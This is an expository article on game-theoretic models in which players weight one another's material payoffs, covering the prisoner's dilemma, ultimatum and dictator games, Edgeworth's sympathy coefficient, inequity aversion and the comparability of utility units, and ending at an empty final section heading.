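# Games in which players' attitudes toward one another enter their payoffs

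## Games, payoffs and the weight one player gives another

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Its models normally start from payoffs, numbers that represent how good each outcome is for each participant, and treat them as given. But people who bargain, trade or fight often care what the other side receives. A parent will give up a lot for a child's small gain, and a business owner may pay to see a competitor lose. One way to model this is to take what each participant receives in money or other material goods and add what the others receive, multiplied by a number for how much the participant cares about them. The number is positive for goodwill, negative for ill will and zero for indifference. Economists have had a version of this method since 1881, and psychologists and biologists later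 developed their own.

### The parts of a game

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of two or more players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. A player's strategy specifies what she will do at every point where she may have to choose, so in a game where everyone moves once, it is just her choice. Her payoff function assigns her a number for every combination of strategies the players might pick.

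The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each of them the same offer. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If neither does, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Silence is the "cooperative" move, since it helps the accomplice, and confession is "defection". With points in place of prison terms, a common version looks like this, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

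| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the others. If the column player cooperates, the row player's best response is to defect, which earns her 5 points instead of 3. If the column player defects, the row player's best response is still to defect, which earns her 1 point instead of 0. A strategy that is a best response whatever the others do is a dominant strategy, and in this game defection is dominant for both players. Two players who care only about their own points therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The social payoff, which is the sum of all players' payoffs, is 2 instead of 6.

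A Nash equilibrium, named after John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only her own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know whether real people would learn to reach such an outcome, so in early 1950 they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

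Some games have no equilibrium if each player must make one definite choice. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One of them wins a point from the other if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. Whatever the two show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player picks among her definite choices with set probabilities. If both players show heads half the time, each expects zero from either side, so neither can gain by changing her strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Mixed strategies don't make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, though. Against an opponent who cooperates with probability q, cooperation brings 3q points on average and defection brings 1 + 4q,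 which is more for every q.

### Dividing a sum: the ultimatum game

The players' choices in the prisoner's dilemma change their total payoff, whereas the ultimatum game is about how money is divided between them. In the version that EconPort's *Ultimatum Game* describes, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split $10. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If she accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she rejects it, both get nothing.

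The usual prediction for players who care only about their own money comes from reasoning backwards. The responder does better with any positive amount than with nothing, so she will accept it. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount possible. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that Nash equilibrium alone does not deliver this result, because every division of the money is an equilibrium. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything under $4. The proposer's best response is to offer exactly $4, and the responder, who gets $4, has no reason to change her plan. Her threat to refuse less is never tested in this equilibrium, but it is not credible, because a selfish responder who was actually offered $3 would take it.

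The prediction of a tiny offer therefore depends on how the responder would react to one, when refusing would lose her some money and lose the proposer more. Any ill will towards a greedy proposer would also show in that choice. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first experiment on the game, with 1,000 German marks that Güth had obtained at a workshop in 1977, and published it in 1982. Responders rejected low offers often enough to make such offers a bad choice for the proposer.

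### Adding the weight

Call what a player receives from an outcome, before any concern for others enters, her material payoff. It may be money, points or, in biology, reproductive success. Let m_i stand for the material payoff of player i, and let w_ij be the weight that player i gives player j, that is, how much i counts one unit of j's material payoff when one unit of her own counts as 1. Her transformed payoff is then

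U_i = m_i + Σ w_ij × m_j

where the sum runs over all players j other than i.

Suppose Ann can take $10 and leave Bob with nothing, or take $8 and let Bob have $6. If her weight on Bob is zero, she compares 10 with 8 and takes the $10. If it is 1/2, sharing is worth 8 + 1/2 × 6 = 11 to her, and she shares. The two options tie at a weight of 1/3. If she dislikes Bob and her weight on him is −1/2, sharing is worth only 5.

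Computing this sum for every player in every cell of a payoff table gives a transformed game with the same players and strategies but new payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a row player who puts a weight of 1/2 on the column player gets 0 + 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 from cooperating alone, where a selfish player would get 0. Two players' weights on each other can differ, so Ann's weight on Bob may be high while Bob's weight on Ann is negative, and a three-player game has six separate weights. Best responses, dominance and equilibrium work the same way on the transformed payoffs as on the material ones, and Nash's theorem still applies because a transformed game with known weights is an ordinary game.

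Some writers scale the formula differently. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), for instance, multiplies a player's own payoff by 1 − δ and the other player's by δ, with δ between 0 and 1. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change her choices, so when δ is below 1, dividing by 1 − δ gives the equivalent weight, δ/(1 − δ). A δ of 1/3 is a weight of 1/2, and a δ of 1/2 is a weight of 1. Only two cases can't be converted. A player with a δ of 1 cares only about the other player's payoff, which no finite weight can express, and spite requires a negative weight, which no δ between 0 and 1 can produce.

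The formula requires one player's payoffs to be comparable with the other's, because a weight of 1/2 means nothing otherwise. The plain prisoner's dilemma doesn't require this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument for defection needs only each player's own ranking of the outcomes. When both players are paid in dollars, the dollar is the common unit. When one could lose her freedom and the other her reputation, whoever builds the model has to choose a unit, and the size of the weight will depend on that choice.

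A game theorist might also object that payoffs are meant to cover everything a player cares about, so concern for others should be in the table from the start. This is right by definition. If 5, 3, 1 and 0 already include all the goodwill the players have, even two very generous players will defect. Keeping material payoffs and weights apart has a practical purpose, because an experimenter can see how much money each player receives but not how much each player values the outcome overall. The separation is useful if a weight estimated from Ann's choices in one game predicts what she does in another, but if every game requires a new weight for her, the formula only redescribes what she did.

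### A footnote of 1881 and its successors

The weighted sum goes back at least to *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), in which the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth considered two people who bargain and can trade only with each other. He drew what he called the contract curve, the set of bargains from which any change that benefits one person harms the other. Self-interest leads them to the curve but does not determine where on it they settle. The "utilitarian point" on the curve maximizes the sum of their utilities.

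In a footnote on page 53 of *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth supposed that the bargainers feel some sympathy for each other. If P is the utility of one party, X, and Π that of the other, Y, then X tries to maximise P + λΠ instead of P, and Y tries to maximise Π + μP. He called λ the "coefficient of effective sympathy". With sympathy, the contract curve is the old curve "between narrower limits", and it shrinks to the utilitarian point as the coefficients rise.

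Edgeworth did not explain why. As the parties move along the curve from the utilitarian point in X's favour, each further unit of utility for X ordinarily takes more from Y than the one before. A selfish X would like to go all the way to the end. An X with a λ of 1/2 wants to stop where another unit for him would take two from Y, because past that point he loses more through sympathy than he gains directly. Both parties would agree to move back from any point beyond it, so the curve now ends there. Y's sympathy shortens the other end in the same way. When both coefficients equal 1, each party wants to stop where another unit for him would take exactly one from the other, so only the utilitarian point remains.

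Edgeworth's sum has the same form as the one above, but it weights utility, by which he meant pleasure, rather than money or goods. Earlier in the book, before the footnote, he had already suggested that for real people the happiness of others, compared with their own, "counts for a fraction". Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, argues that sympathy was important to the scheme. Edgeworth thought that most real bargaining, between unions and employers or between nations, lacks the competition that would settle its terms. On Baccini's reading, bargainers who were partly altruistic would reach the utilitarian settlement without an outside authority to impose it. Other historians, including Philip Mirowski, think Edgeworth wanted an arbitrator. Baccini concedes that purely self-interested parties will not agree to the utilitarian settlement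 if it leaves one of them worse off than no deal at all. Later economists kept the contract curve but largely discarded the utilitarian design around it, which Baccini traces to Alfred Marshall's review of the book in the year it appeared.

Social psychologists and biologists arrived at the weighted sum in other ways. Following work by David Messick and Charles McClintock in the 1960s, social psychologists measure people's "social value orientation", which *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) defines as the weight individuals assign to their own and others' outcomes. In biology the weight is genetic relatedness, r. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, an act that lowers the actor's fitness by c and raises a relative's by b can spread when r times b exceeds c. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* shows how a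 large enough r turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which cooperation is stable. The kin-selection payoff table in *Dynamic utility* is the transformed game with r as the weight and every entry divided by 1 + r.

In experimental economics, Güth and Kocher credit the ultimatum game with prompting a run of formal models of concern for others. In one of these, David Levine's 1998 model, a player's weight on an opponent depends partly on how altruistic the opponent is. Güth and Kocher count 37 mentions of the ultimatum game in Levine's paper. Algorithmic game theory, the branch closest to computer science, studies altruism mainly for its effect on the total a group achieves. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) takes a similar approach, using the "altruism level" of a game, which measures how much incentive a selfish person needs in order to act cooperatively.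 The two-player formula is still in common use. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, applies it to a prisoner's dilemma whose players are unsure of each other's altruism, and allows only weights of zero or more.

Jiawei Li's *Interdependent Relationships in Game Theory* (2016) claims more novelty than this history supports. Li calls the weight a "relationship" and builds payoffs from it with the formula given above. He says that players give one another a weight of zero in non-cooperative games and one in cooperative games. He concludes that a significant set of games falls into neither category and that these games "have not been investigated in game theory before". He cites bargaining research by Gary Bolton and by Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth, and grants that the "interdependent preference" in that literature is quite similar to his own concept. He does not cite Edgeworth,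 Hamilton or Levine.

Li extends the formula by giving each player a further set of numbers, "supposed relationships", that represent her beliefs about the other players' weights, and by letting both weights and beliefs change as a game repeats. Levine's players were already uncertain about one another's altruism, so the beliefs also have a precedent. Li's boldest step is to propose a single model meant to contain both cooperative and non-cooperative game theory.

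## Which attitudes a single number can represent

Li divides the possible weights into five attitudes. Player i is hostile to player j when w_ij is below 0, non-cooperative when it is 0, sub-cooperative when it lies between 0 and 1, cooperative when it is 1, and dedicated when it is above 1. Li thinks the sub-cooperative attitude is common, because people care about what others receive, but less than they care about their own share. His example of hostility is the suicide attacker, who gives up his life to hurt a government. His examples of dedication are parents toward their children and religious believers toward their god.

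The size of a weight is the most a player will give up for each dollar the other gains or, if the weight is negative, loses. A mother who gives up $10 so that her son gets $6 must have a weight on him of at least 10/6, or about 1.67, which makes her dedicated. Li's other examples are harder to classify. An attacker whose weight is only −1/100 will still give up his life if he thinks the damage is more than a hundred times as great as his own loss, so the attack shows that his weight is negative but not its size. The believer is hard to classify because it is unclear what material payoff a god receives.

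The player's attitude changes at a weight of −1, though Li has no separate name for that weight. At −1 the transformed payoff is m_i − m_j, so the player cares only about how much more she gets than the other player. Below −1 she would pay more than a dollar to make the other player lose one. In one of Li's bargaining examples, a responder with a weight of −2 refuses any offer under two-thirds of the money.

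Other economists allow a narrower range of weights. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, keeps the weight strictly between −1 and 1, so a player always cares less about raising or lowering an opponent's money than about raising his own. This rules out Li's dedicated parent and even his exactly cooperative player. The restriction matters little for Levine's purpose, which is to explain laboratory games between anonymous strangers.

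Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, allows weights up to and including 1. His players maximize (1 − r) times their own payoff plus r times a social payoff. When the social payoff is the sum of everyone's material payoffs, a player's own payoff has a total weight of (1 − r) + r = 1 and everyone else's has weight r, so r is the weight w. Milchtaich excludes values of r above 1 because they would make 1 − r negative. He sets no general lower limit, but notes that r must stay above −1 in some settings.

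### Attitudes on a circle

Social psychologists draw the same attitudes as directions. Put a person's own payoff on the horizontal axis of a graph and the other person's payoff on the vertical axis. In the scheme that Griesinger and Livingston proposed in 1973, an angle describes the direction in which the person would like the outcome to move, and she values an outcome at

cos(angle) × m_i + sin(angle) × m_j

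When the cosine is positive, dividing by it leaves her choices unchanged and gives m_i + tan(angle) × m_j, so her weight w is the tangent of the angle.

| Angle | Weight on self | Weight on other | w | Li's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 | no finite value | none |
| 63.4° | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2 | dedicated |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | cooperative |
| 26.6° | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1/2 | sub-cooperative |
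| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | non-cooperative |
| −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1 | hostile |
| −90° | 0 | −1 | no finite value | none |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | none | none |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | none | none |

Li sets every player's weight on herself at 1, which rules out some attitudes in the table, including pure altruism at 90°. A pure altruist cares only about the other person, so she would give up $10 for Bob to have one more cent. A player in Li's model would do this only if her weight on Bob's payoff were at least 1,000. In any game with a limited range of payoffs, a large enough weight reproduces nearly all of the pure altruist's choices. The two still differ when Bob gets the same either way, because the pure altruist doesn't care what she gets herself, while a player with any finite weight takes the larger amount.

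Li's scale has no equivalent for attitudes that put a negative weight on oneself. A person at 135° is a kind of martyr, who wants to lose and wants the other person to gain. The tangent of 135° is −1, the same as for a competitor at −45°, but the two want opposite things, because dividing by a negative number reverses every preference. A person at 180° wants less for herself and is indifferent to what the other person gets. Such people are uncommon, and Li's suicide attacker is not one of them, because he loses something he values in order to do harm. A positive weight on himself and a negative one on his target describe him well enough.

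To find someone's angle, psychologists have her divide money between herself and a stranger. *Social preferences correlate with cortical thickness of the orbito-frontal cortex* uses the ring measure, in which she makes 24 choices between neighbouring points on a circle. In one choice, she can take €28 and give the other person €22.50, or take €29.50 and give the other person €18.90. The first option gives her €1.50 less and the other person €3.60 more, so she should choose it if the weight she puts on the other person's money is above 1.50/3.60, or about 0.42. Adding up all 24 choices gives her angle.

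The slider measure has six items, each with a range of possible divisions. *Slow touch targeting CT-fibres does not increase prosocial behaviour in economic laboratory tasks* classifies scores above 57.15° as altruistic, between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive. The tangents of the three boundaries are 1.55, 0.41 and −0.21. So a psychologist's "individualist" may be mildly hostile or fairly sub-cooperative on Li's scale, where only exactly zero is "non-cooperative".

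These tangents are only rough guides to the weight, because possible scores run from −16.26° to 61.39°. A pure altruist, who gives the other person as much as every item allows, scores 61.39°, whose tangent is 1.83, but no finite weight describes her. Few people score near that maximum. In the Polish and Swedish samples of *Future of nature, our future*, 3 of 301 people scored as altruistic. The result also depends on the test used, since Liu and colleagues find only moderate agreement between the slider measure and another common test of social value orientation.

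A social value orientation describes one person and is supposed to stay the same across partners, whereas Li's w_ij is specific to a pair. Someone who scores 0° with an anonymous stranger may still be dedicated to her daughter and hostile to her former business partner.

### Why people give part of the money

The dictator game is the simplest test of a fixed weight. One player has a sum of money and decides how much of it to pass to another player, who has no say. Suppose Ann has $10 and passes s dollars to Bob. Her transformed payoff is

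(10 − s) + w × s = 10 − (1 − w) × s

If w is below 1, every dollar she passes lowers this amount, so she keeps everything. If w is above 1, every dollar raises it, so she gives everything away. If w is exactly 1, all divisions are equally good to her. No weight makes $3 her single best choice.

Many people do give something like $3. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, review two experiments. In the experiment by Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton, about 20 percent of subjects gave nothing, 60 percent gave something but less than half, and 20 percent gave half. In Andreoni and Miller's, the shares were about 40, 20 and 40 percent. Almost nobody gave more than half. A weight below 1 explains only the people who gave nothing. A weight of exactly 1 is compatible with any gift, but it doesn't explain why the gifts stop at half.

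Two games in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) suggest that a fixed weight can fail even in yes-or-no choices, where it only has to rank two options. In both games, player B could give up 100 units of laboratory money so that player A would gain 400. Any B with a weight above 1/4 should do so in both games, and any B with a lower weight should refuse in both. When the sacrifice took B from 700 to 600 and A from 200 to 600, leaving them equal, 73 percent of subjects made it. Only 33 percent did when it took B from 600 to 500 and A from 300 to 700, leaving B behind. The first group were students in Berkeley and the second in Barcelona, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the gap is large.

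### A weight that depends on who is ahead

Fehr and Schmidt build this difference into the payoffs. They assume that people dislike inequality between themselves and others, and dislike it at least as much when they have less as when they have more. They call this inequity aversion. With two players, the formula is

U_i = m_i − a × max(m_j − m_i, 0) − b × max(m_i − m_j, 0)

The parameter a measures how much player i minds being behind, and b measures how much she minds being ahead. The value of b is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than a. At most one of the two penalties applies to any outcome.

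On either side of equality, the formula is a weighted sum of the two payoffs. When i is behind, U_i = m_i − a(m_j − m_i) = (1 + a)m_i − a × m_j. Dividing by 1 + a, so that i's own payoff has weight 1, gives j's payoff a weight of −a/(1 + a). When i is ahead, U_i = m_i − b(m_i − m_j) = (1 − b)m_i + b × m_j, and dividing by 1 − b gives j's payoff a weight of b/(1 − b). The restriction b < 1 keeps this divisor positive.

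An inequity-averse player is therefore hostile, in Li's sense, to anyone richer than herself, and sub-cooperative, cooperative or dedicated to anyone poorer. If a is 4, her weight when behind is −0.8, so she will pay a dollar to cost the other player $1.25. This weight never reaches −1, however large a is. If b is 0.5, her weight when ahead is 1, and she is just willing to give the other player a dollar.

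These two weights apply only to comparisons between outcomes on the same side of equality, because the two divisors differ. A player with an a of 1 and a b of 0.6 has weights of −1/2 and 3/2. She prefers 7 for herself and 9 for the other player to 6 for herself and 4 for the other, because the first outcome is worth 5 under the original formula and the second is worth 4.8. Using the weights alone would reverse her preference, making the first outcome worth 2.5 and the second 12.

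In the dictator game, inequity aversion explains why people don't give more than half. If b is above 0.5, Ann's weight on Bob is above 1 while she is ahead, so she keeps giving until they have $5 each. Then her weight on him turns negative and she stops. If b is below 0.5, she gives nothing. This doesn't explain the people who gave $1 to $4, and Fehr and Schmidt accept that the data refute the prediction. They fix this by letting each further dollar of advantage bother her more than the last. Giving Bob a dollar narrows the gap between them by two dollars, so she keeps giving until narrowing it by another dollar is worth only 50 cents to her, which can happen anywhere between nothing and half.

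Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, which would require a negative b, but leave them out because they have almost no effect on the equilibria of the games in their article. Charness and Rabin include them. When player B is ahead, she values an outcome at (1 − ρ)m_B + ρ × m_A, and when she is behind, at (1 − σ)m_B + σ × m_A. Relative to the weight on m_B, the weights on m_A are ρ/(1 − ρ) and σ/(1 − σ). Setting ρ to b and σ to −a gives Fehr and Schmidt's two-player formula, and other values give other types of player.

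| Type of player | Weight on someone who has more | Weight on someone who has less |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | w | w |
| Competitive | negative | negative |
| Inequity-averse | −a/(1 + a) | b/(1 − b) |
| Social-welfare | positive | positive, and usually larger |

Charness and Rabin's experiments favour the last row. B could choose between 400 for each player and 375 for herself with 750 for A. An inequity-averse B would never choose the second, since it costs her money and leaves her behind, yet about half of the subjects did. B gives up only 25 for A to gain 350, so a weight of about 0.07 on A's payoff is enough to justify the choice. The 33 percent who sacrificed 100 and fell behind also contradict Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which would require 300b − 200a to exceed 100. This is impossible if b is no larger than a and below 1.

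Some subjects objected to being behind. When B could raise A's payoff from 400 to 750 at no cost to herself, 31 percent refused. Charness and Rabin grant that their results may be consistent with Fehr and Schmidt's claim that inequity aversion in 40 percent of people would explain the earlier experiments. For Charness and Rabin's subjects as a group, the best-fitting weight on another person's payoff is roughly 0.74 when that person has less and about zero when that person has more.

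### A weight that changes gradually

Cox and Sadiraj, in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences and a New Model*, ran a dictator game in which both players started with $10 and every dollar the dictator sent became three dollars for the other player. Sending any money left the dictator with less than the other player, but 19 of 30 dictators sent some. A dictator who put a fixed weight above 1/3 on the other player's money should have sent all $10. The 19 sent about $5.70 on average, so at least some of them sent only part of their money.

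Cox and Sadiraj propose a curved formula in place of a straight or kinked one. If m is the chooser's money and y the other person's, the chooser maximizes (m^c + k × y^c)/c, where c is below 1 and k is at least 0 and below 1. The weight k is still fixed, but it multiplies a power of y instead of y itself. When c is 0, the chooser maximizes the product m × y^k instead. The weight on one more dollar for the other person is k × (m/y)^(1−c). It equals k when the two have the same amount, rises as the chooser gets further ahead and falls as she drops behind. If k is 1/2 and c is 0, Ann gives Bob $3.33 in the ordinary dictator game, which leaves her with twice as much as he has.

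Levine had already raised a problem for formulas of this kind. Given everything else Ann owns, a dollar is worth almost the same to her whether she leaves the laboratory with $5 or $10, so the curve must apply to the money in this one game. But then the best choice in each game may be wasteful when the games are considered together. Suppose Ann, with the same k and c, plays two dictator games with Bob, each with $10, and Bob receives one dollar for each dollar she sends in the first game and three in the second. If she considers each game separately, she sends $3.33 both times, and Bob gets $13.33. If she sent nothing in the first game and $6.67 in the second, she would keep just as much and Bob would get $20. A fixed weight on money avoids this waste but cannot produce a gift of $3.33.

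Milchtaich justifies keeping the straight-line formula by pointing out that many of the effects he studies already appear when the weight is very close to zero. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the same effects may appear in more complicated models when concern for others is weak. This argument applies to Cox and Sadiraj's curve, but not to inequity aversion at the point where payoffs are equal, because the weight jumps from one value to another there.

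With more than two players, putting the same positive weight on each other person's payoff can also fail to predict choices. Charness and Rabin (2000) suggested in *Social Preferences* that people care about their own payoff, the total of everyone's payoffs and the lowest payoff. Cox and Sadiraj let dictators choose how much three other people would get, while the dictator always got $15. One option gave the others $5, $20 and $20, and another gave them $5, $7 and $38. The second has the higher total and the same lowest payoff, so anyone with Charness and Rabin's preferences, or with the same positive weight on each person, should prefer it. Only 5 of 33 dictators chose it, and 23 chose the first. In a companion experiment, where the total stayed the same and the lowest payoff varied, only 2 of 32 dictators chose the option that was best for the poorest person. Cox and Sadiraj's curve can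 account for most of these choices because the weight on each person shrinks as that person gets richer.

### Attitudes that payoffs do not capture

All of these formulas depend only on the players' final payoffs, so they predict the same choice whenever the available payoffs are the same. Charness and Rabin tested this by having B choose between 400 for each player and 750 for A with 375 for B. When A had no earlier move, 48 percent of subjects in Barcelona and 50 percent in Berkeley gave up the 25 to help A. When B faced the same choice after A had turned down 550 for each player, only 7 percent in Barcelona and 18 percent in Berkeley did. Charness and Rabin account for this with a third number, which lowers B's weight on A after A has behaved badly.

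Fehr and Schmidt suggest that a and b may already represent a concern with other people's intentions. If so, a and b would have to change whenever the same payoffs came about in a different way.

A fixed weight on another player's payoff also cannot represent some attitudes toward promises and lies. Suppose Ann would never give Bob $5 unprompted but does pay him $5 that she promised him. Either transfer costs Ann $5 and gives Bob $5, so her weight on Bob's payoff would have to be below 1 to explain the first choice and at least 1 to explain the second. Or suppose Ann refuses to tell a lie that would bring her and Bob $5 each. Raising her weight on Bob's payoff only makes the lie more attractive to her. A weight below −1 would explain her refusal, but then she would also turn down an honest $5 for each of them. A modeller can subtract a penalty for lying or breaking a promise, but the penalty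 applies to an act and is not a weight on anyone's payoff. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), a later survey of the field, has a separate section on preferences for honesty.

Some people also care about the procedure itself. A father with one toy and two children may give the children equal weight, so that giving the toy to his son is as good to him as giving it to his daughter. Tossing a coin is worth the average of these two equal values, so he should not mind whether he tosses it or just picks a child. This holds for straight, kinked and curved formulas, as long as he averages over the two results of the toss. If he insists on the coin because it is fairer, he cares that each child had a chance, which is not part of either child's final payoff.

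## What exactly a player cares about

The formulas so far start from what each player receives and then add concern for the others. They give wrong answers if the starting numbers already include that concern, or if the players' numbers are in different units. They also assume that Ann cares about what Bob gets, but she may instead care about how satisfied he is, and his satisfaction may depend partly on hers.

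### Whether the payoffs already include concern for others

The objection that payoffs should already include a player's concern for others often rests on revealed preference, the view that payoffs record only what a player would choose. Payoffs of 5 for one outcome and 3 for another then mean only that she would choose the first, whatever her reasons. The economist Ken Binmore, who defended this view in his 1994 book *Playing Fair*, insisted on separating the construction of the payoff table from the analysis of the game. A player who would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit him does not rank the outcomes as the prisoner's dilemma requires, so she is not playing one.

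If the payoff table already includes everything the players care about, adding weights for their concern for each other counts that concern twice and can change the prediction. Suppose Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma for 5, 3, 1 or 0 points, and each puts a weight of 1/2 on the other's points. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 1/2 × 3 = 4.5 to Ann. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 5, so she defects if she expects Bob to cooperate. Now suppose an analyst mistakes these transformed payoffs for material ones and adds half of Bob's transformed payoff to Ann's. Mutual cooperation rises to 4.5 + 1/2 × 4.5 = 6.75 and defection only to 5 + 1/2 × 2.5 = 6.25, so the analyst wrongly predicts that she will cooperate. The mistake has the same effect as raising her weight from 1/2 to 0.8.

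The usual reply is that the weights apply to material payoffs, not final ones. In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) separates the two by distinguishing a game form, a game protocol and a game. A game form specifies who can move when, and what they know at that point. A game protocol adds the material consequences, such as the dollars each player gets. A game also includes the players' preferences. An experimenter can set the protocol, but the subjects bring their own preferences, so Weibull denies that the ultimatum game is a game in the theoretical sense. The weights multiply the material payoffs in the protocol, and the transformed payoffs are a hypothesis about the players' preferences.

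Even the prisoner's dilemma needs an assumption about what the players care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates that both bank robbers care much more about their own freedom than about their accomplice's welfare. Without that assumption, readers couldn't tell from the prison terms how the robbers rank the outcomes.

Weibull illustrates the point with a simplified ultimatum protocol. The proposer can split $100 evenly or offer the responder $10, and the responder can refuse only the low offer. Early experimenters would have expected the proposer to offer $10 and the responder to take it. Many real proposers offered much more than the minimum, and researchers at first took such results as evidence against backward reasoning. But the expectation assumed that the responder preferred $10 to nothing and would act on that preference, that the proposer knew this, and that the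 proposer preferred $90 to an even split and would act accordingly. If the responder would rather both got nothing than accept $10, and the proposer knows it, backward reasoning predicts the even split.

Each player can rank the three possible results in six ways, leaving ties aside, so this protocol allows 36 different games. Fewer are possible if each player puts a fixed weight on the other's money. To a responder with weight w on the proposer's money, the even split is worth 50 + 50w, accepting the low offer 10 + 90w, and refusing it 0. She refuses the low offer if w is below −1/9. No value of w makes the even split her worst result, which excludes two of her six rankings. Likewise, no weight makes the accepted low offer the proposer's worst result. Each player therefore has four possible rankings, so the weighted sum reduces the 36 games to 16 before anyone has moved.

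Binmore's side is right that nobody should add weights to the final payoff table, because it already includes everything the players care about. That table can still be a prisoner's dilemma when the players are unselfish. For example, two volunteers raising money for rival charities can face payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, even though neither keeps any of the money.

The other side is right that somebody has to find out what the final table contains. An experimenter who infers it from the choices in the game itself can never show that the theory is wrong, because any subject who cooperates can be described as playing a different game. A single choice also reveals little about a player's preferences, since Ann may defect because she prefers exploiting Bob to cooperating with him, or because she expects him to defect. Weibull therefore suggests asking subjects to rank every possible course of play,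 and then testing whether they play the resulting game as the theory predicts.

Material payoffs don't have to be money. *Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison 2011) starts from "base payoffs", the utility an outcome would bring someone who had not yet thought about its effect on the other players. These can include the pleasure of behaving fairly or the pain of betrayal, but not pleasure at another player's good fortune. Base payoffs are harder to measure than money. If an experimenter asks Ann how happy she would be with $8 for herself and $6 for Bob, her answer will include her feelings about Bob's $6, so it can't serve as a base payoff.

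### Comparable units

Economists often measure utility with a method developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Ann's worst outcome gets 0 and her best gets 1. If she is indifferent between a third outcome and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of the best and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 0.7. The end points are arbitrary, so a scale from 20 to 120 would describe her preferences just as well. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, therefore doesn't change anyone's best responses, even if the other players' payoffs stay the same.

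With weights he no longer can. Here is the prisoner's dilemma with the column player's payoffs multiplied by 10:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 30 | 0, 50 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 10 |

For selfish players, this is the same game as before. But a row player who puts weight w on the column player's payoff now gets 3 + 30w from cooperating with a cooperator and 5 from defecting, so she cooperates if w is above 1/15. Against a defector, she gets 50w from cooperating and 1 + 10w from defecting, so she cooperates if w is above 1/40. In the original table, these thresholds were 2/3 and 1/4. A row player with a weight of 0.1 would always defect in the original and always cooperate here, although the column player's preferences are the same in both. To describe the same row player after multiplying the column player's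 payoffs by 10, the analyst has to divide her weight by 10.

Levine concedes that his altruism coefficient depends on the units, and that everyone's utility must be in the "same" interpersonally comparable units. He uses money. Jamison shows that when payoffs are weighted sums, multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive number leaves all preferences unchanged, as does adding a constant to any player's payoffs. For example, converting everyone's payoffs from dollars to cents has no effect on preferences, but converting only one player's can change them.

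Changing the unit changes the size of a weight, but not whether it is positive, negative or zero. Li's hostile players therefore stay hostile under any change of scale, but his cooperative players, whose weight is exactly 1, do not stay cooperative. Multiplying Bob's payoffs by 10 turns Ann's weight of 1 into 0.1, which Li would call sub-cooperative, though her feelings about Bob haven't changed.

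Money gives the weights a common unit, but Ann may care about other people's welfare rather than their money. Suppose she counts Bob's welfare and Carl's each half as much as her own. Bob is so poor that a dollar does him three times as much good as it does her, so her weight on his dollars is 3/2, and she gives him money. Carl is rich, and a dollar does him only a third as much good as it does her, so her weight on his dollars is 1/6. An experimenter who looks only at the money will conclude that she likes Bob much better than Carl, although she values their welfare equally. *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* allows for this by having each player care about his own money and about the other's utility from money, with a separate utility curve for each.

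Economists have argued since at least the 1930s over whether anyone can compare two people's utility. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) reply in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* that their models require the comparison only within one person's preferences. Ann has to decide how much Bob's gains matter to her, but nobody has to establish whether his pleasure is greater than hers. This is enough to predict what Ann will do, but not to add up everyone's welfare or to say that Ann is more altruistic than Bob.

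A modeller also has to decide whose payoffs to count. When a responder in an ultimatum experiment refuses an offer, the money goes back to the experimenter. Levine sees no reason for subjects to feel differently about the experimenter than about one another, but he assumes that the returned money has no value to the experimenter. To check this, he suggests that the experimenter name another subject, who takes no further part in the game, to receive all the money that the players don't get. In his theory this should change the results, because a refusal would then benefit someone.

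### Caring about another person's satisfaction

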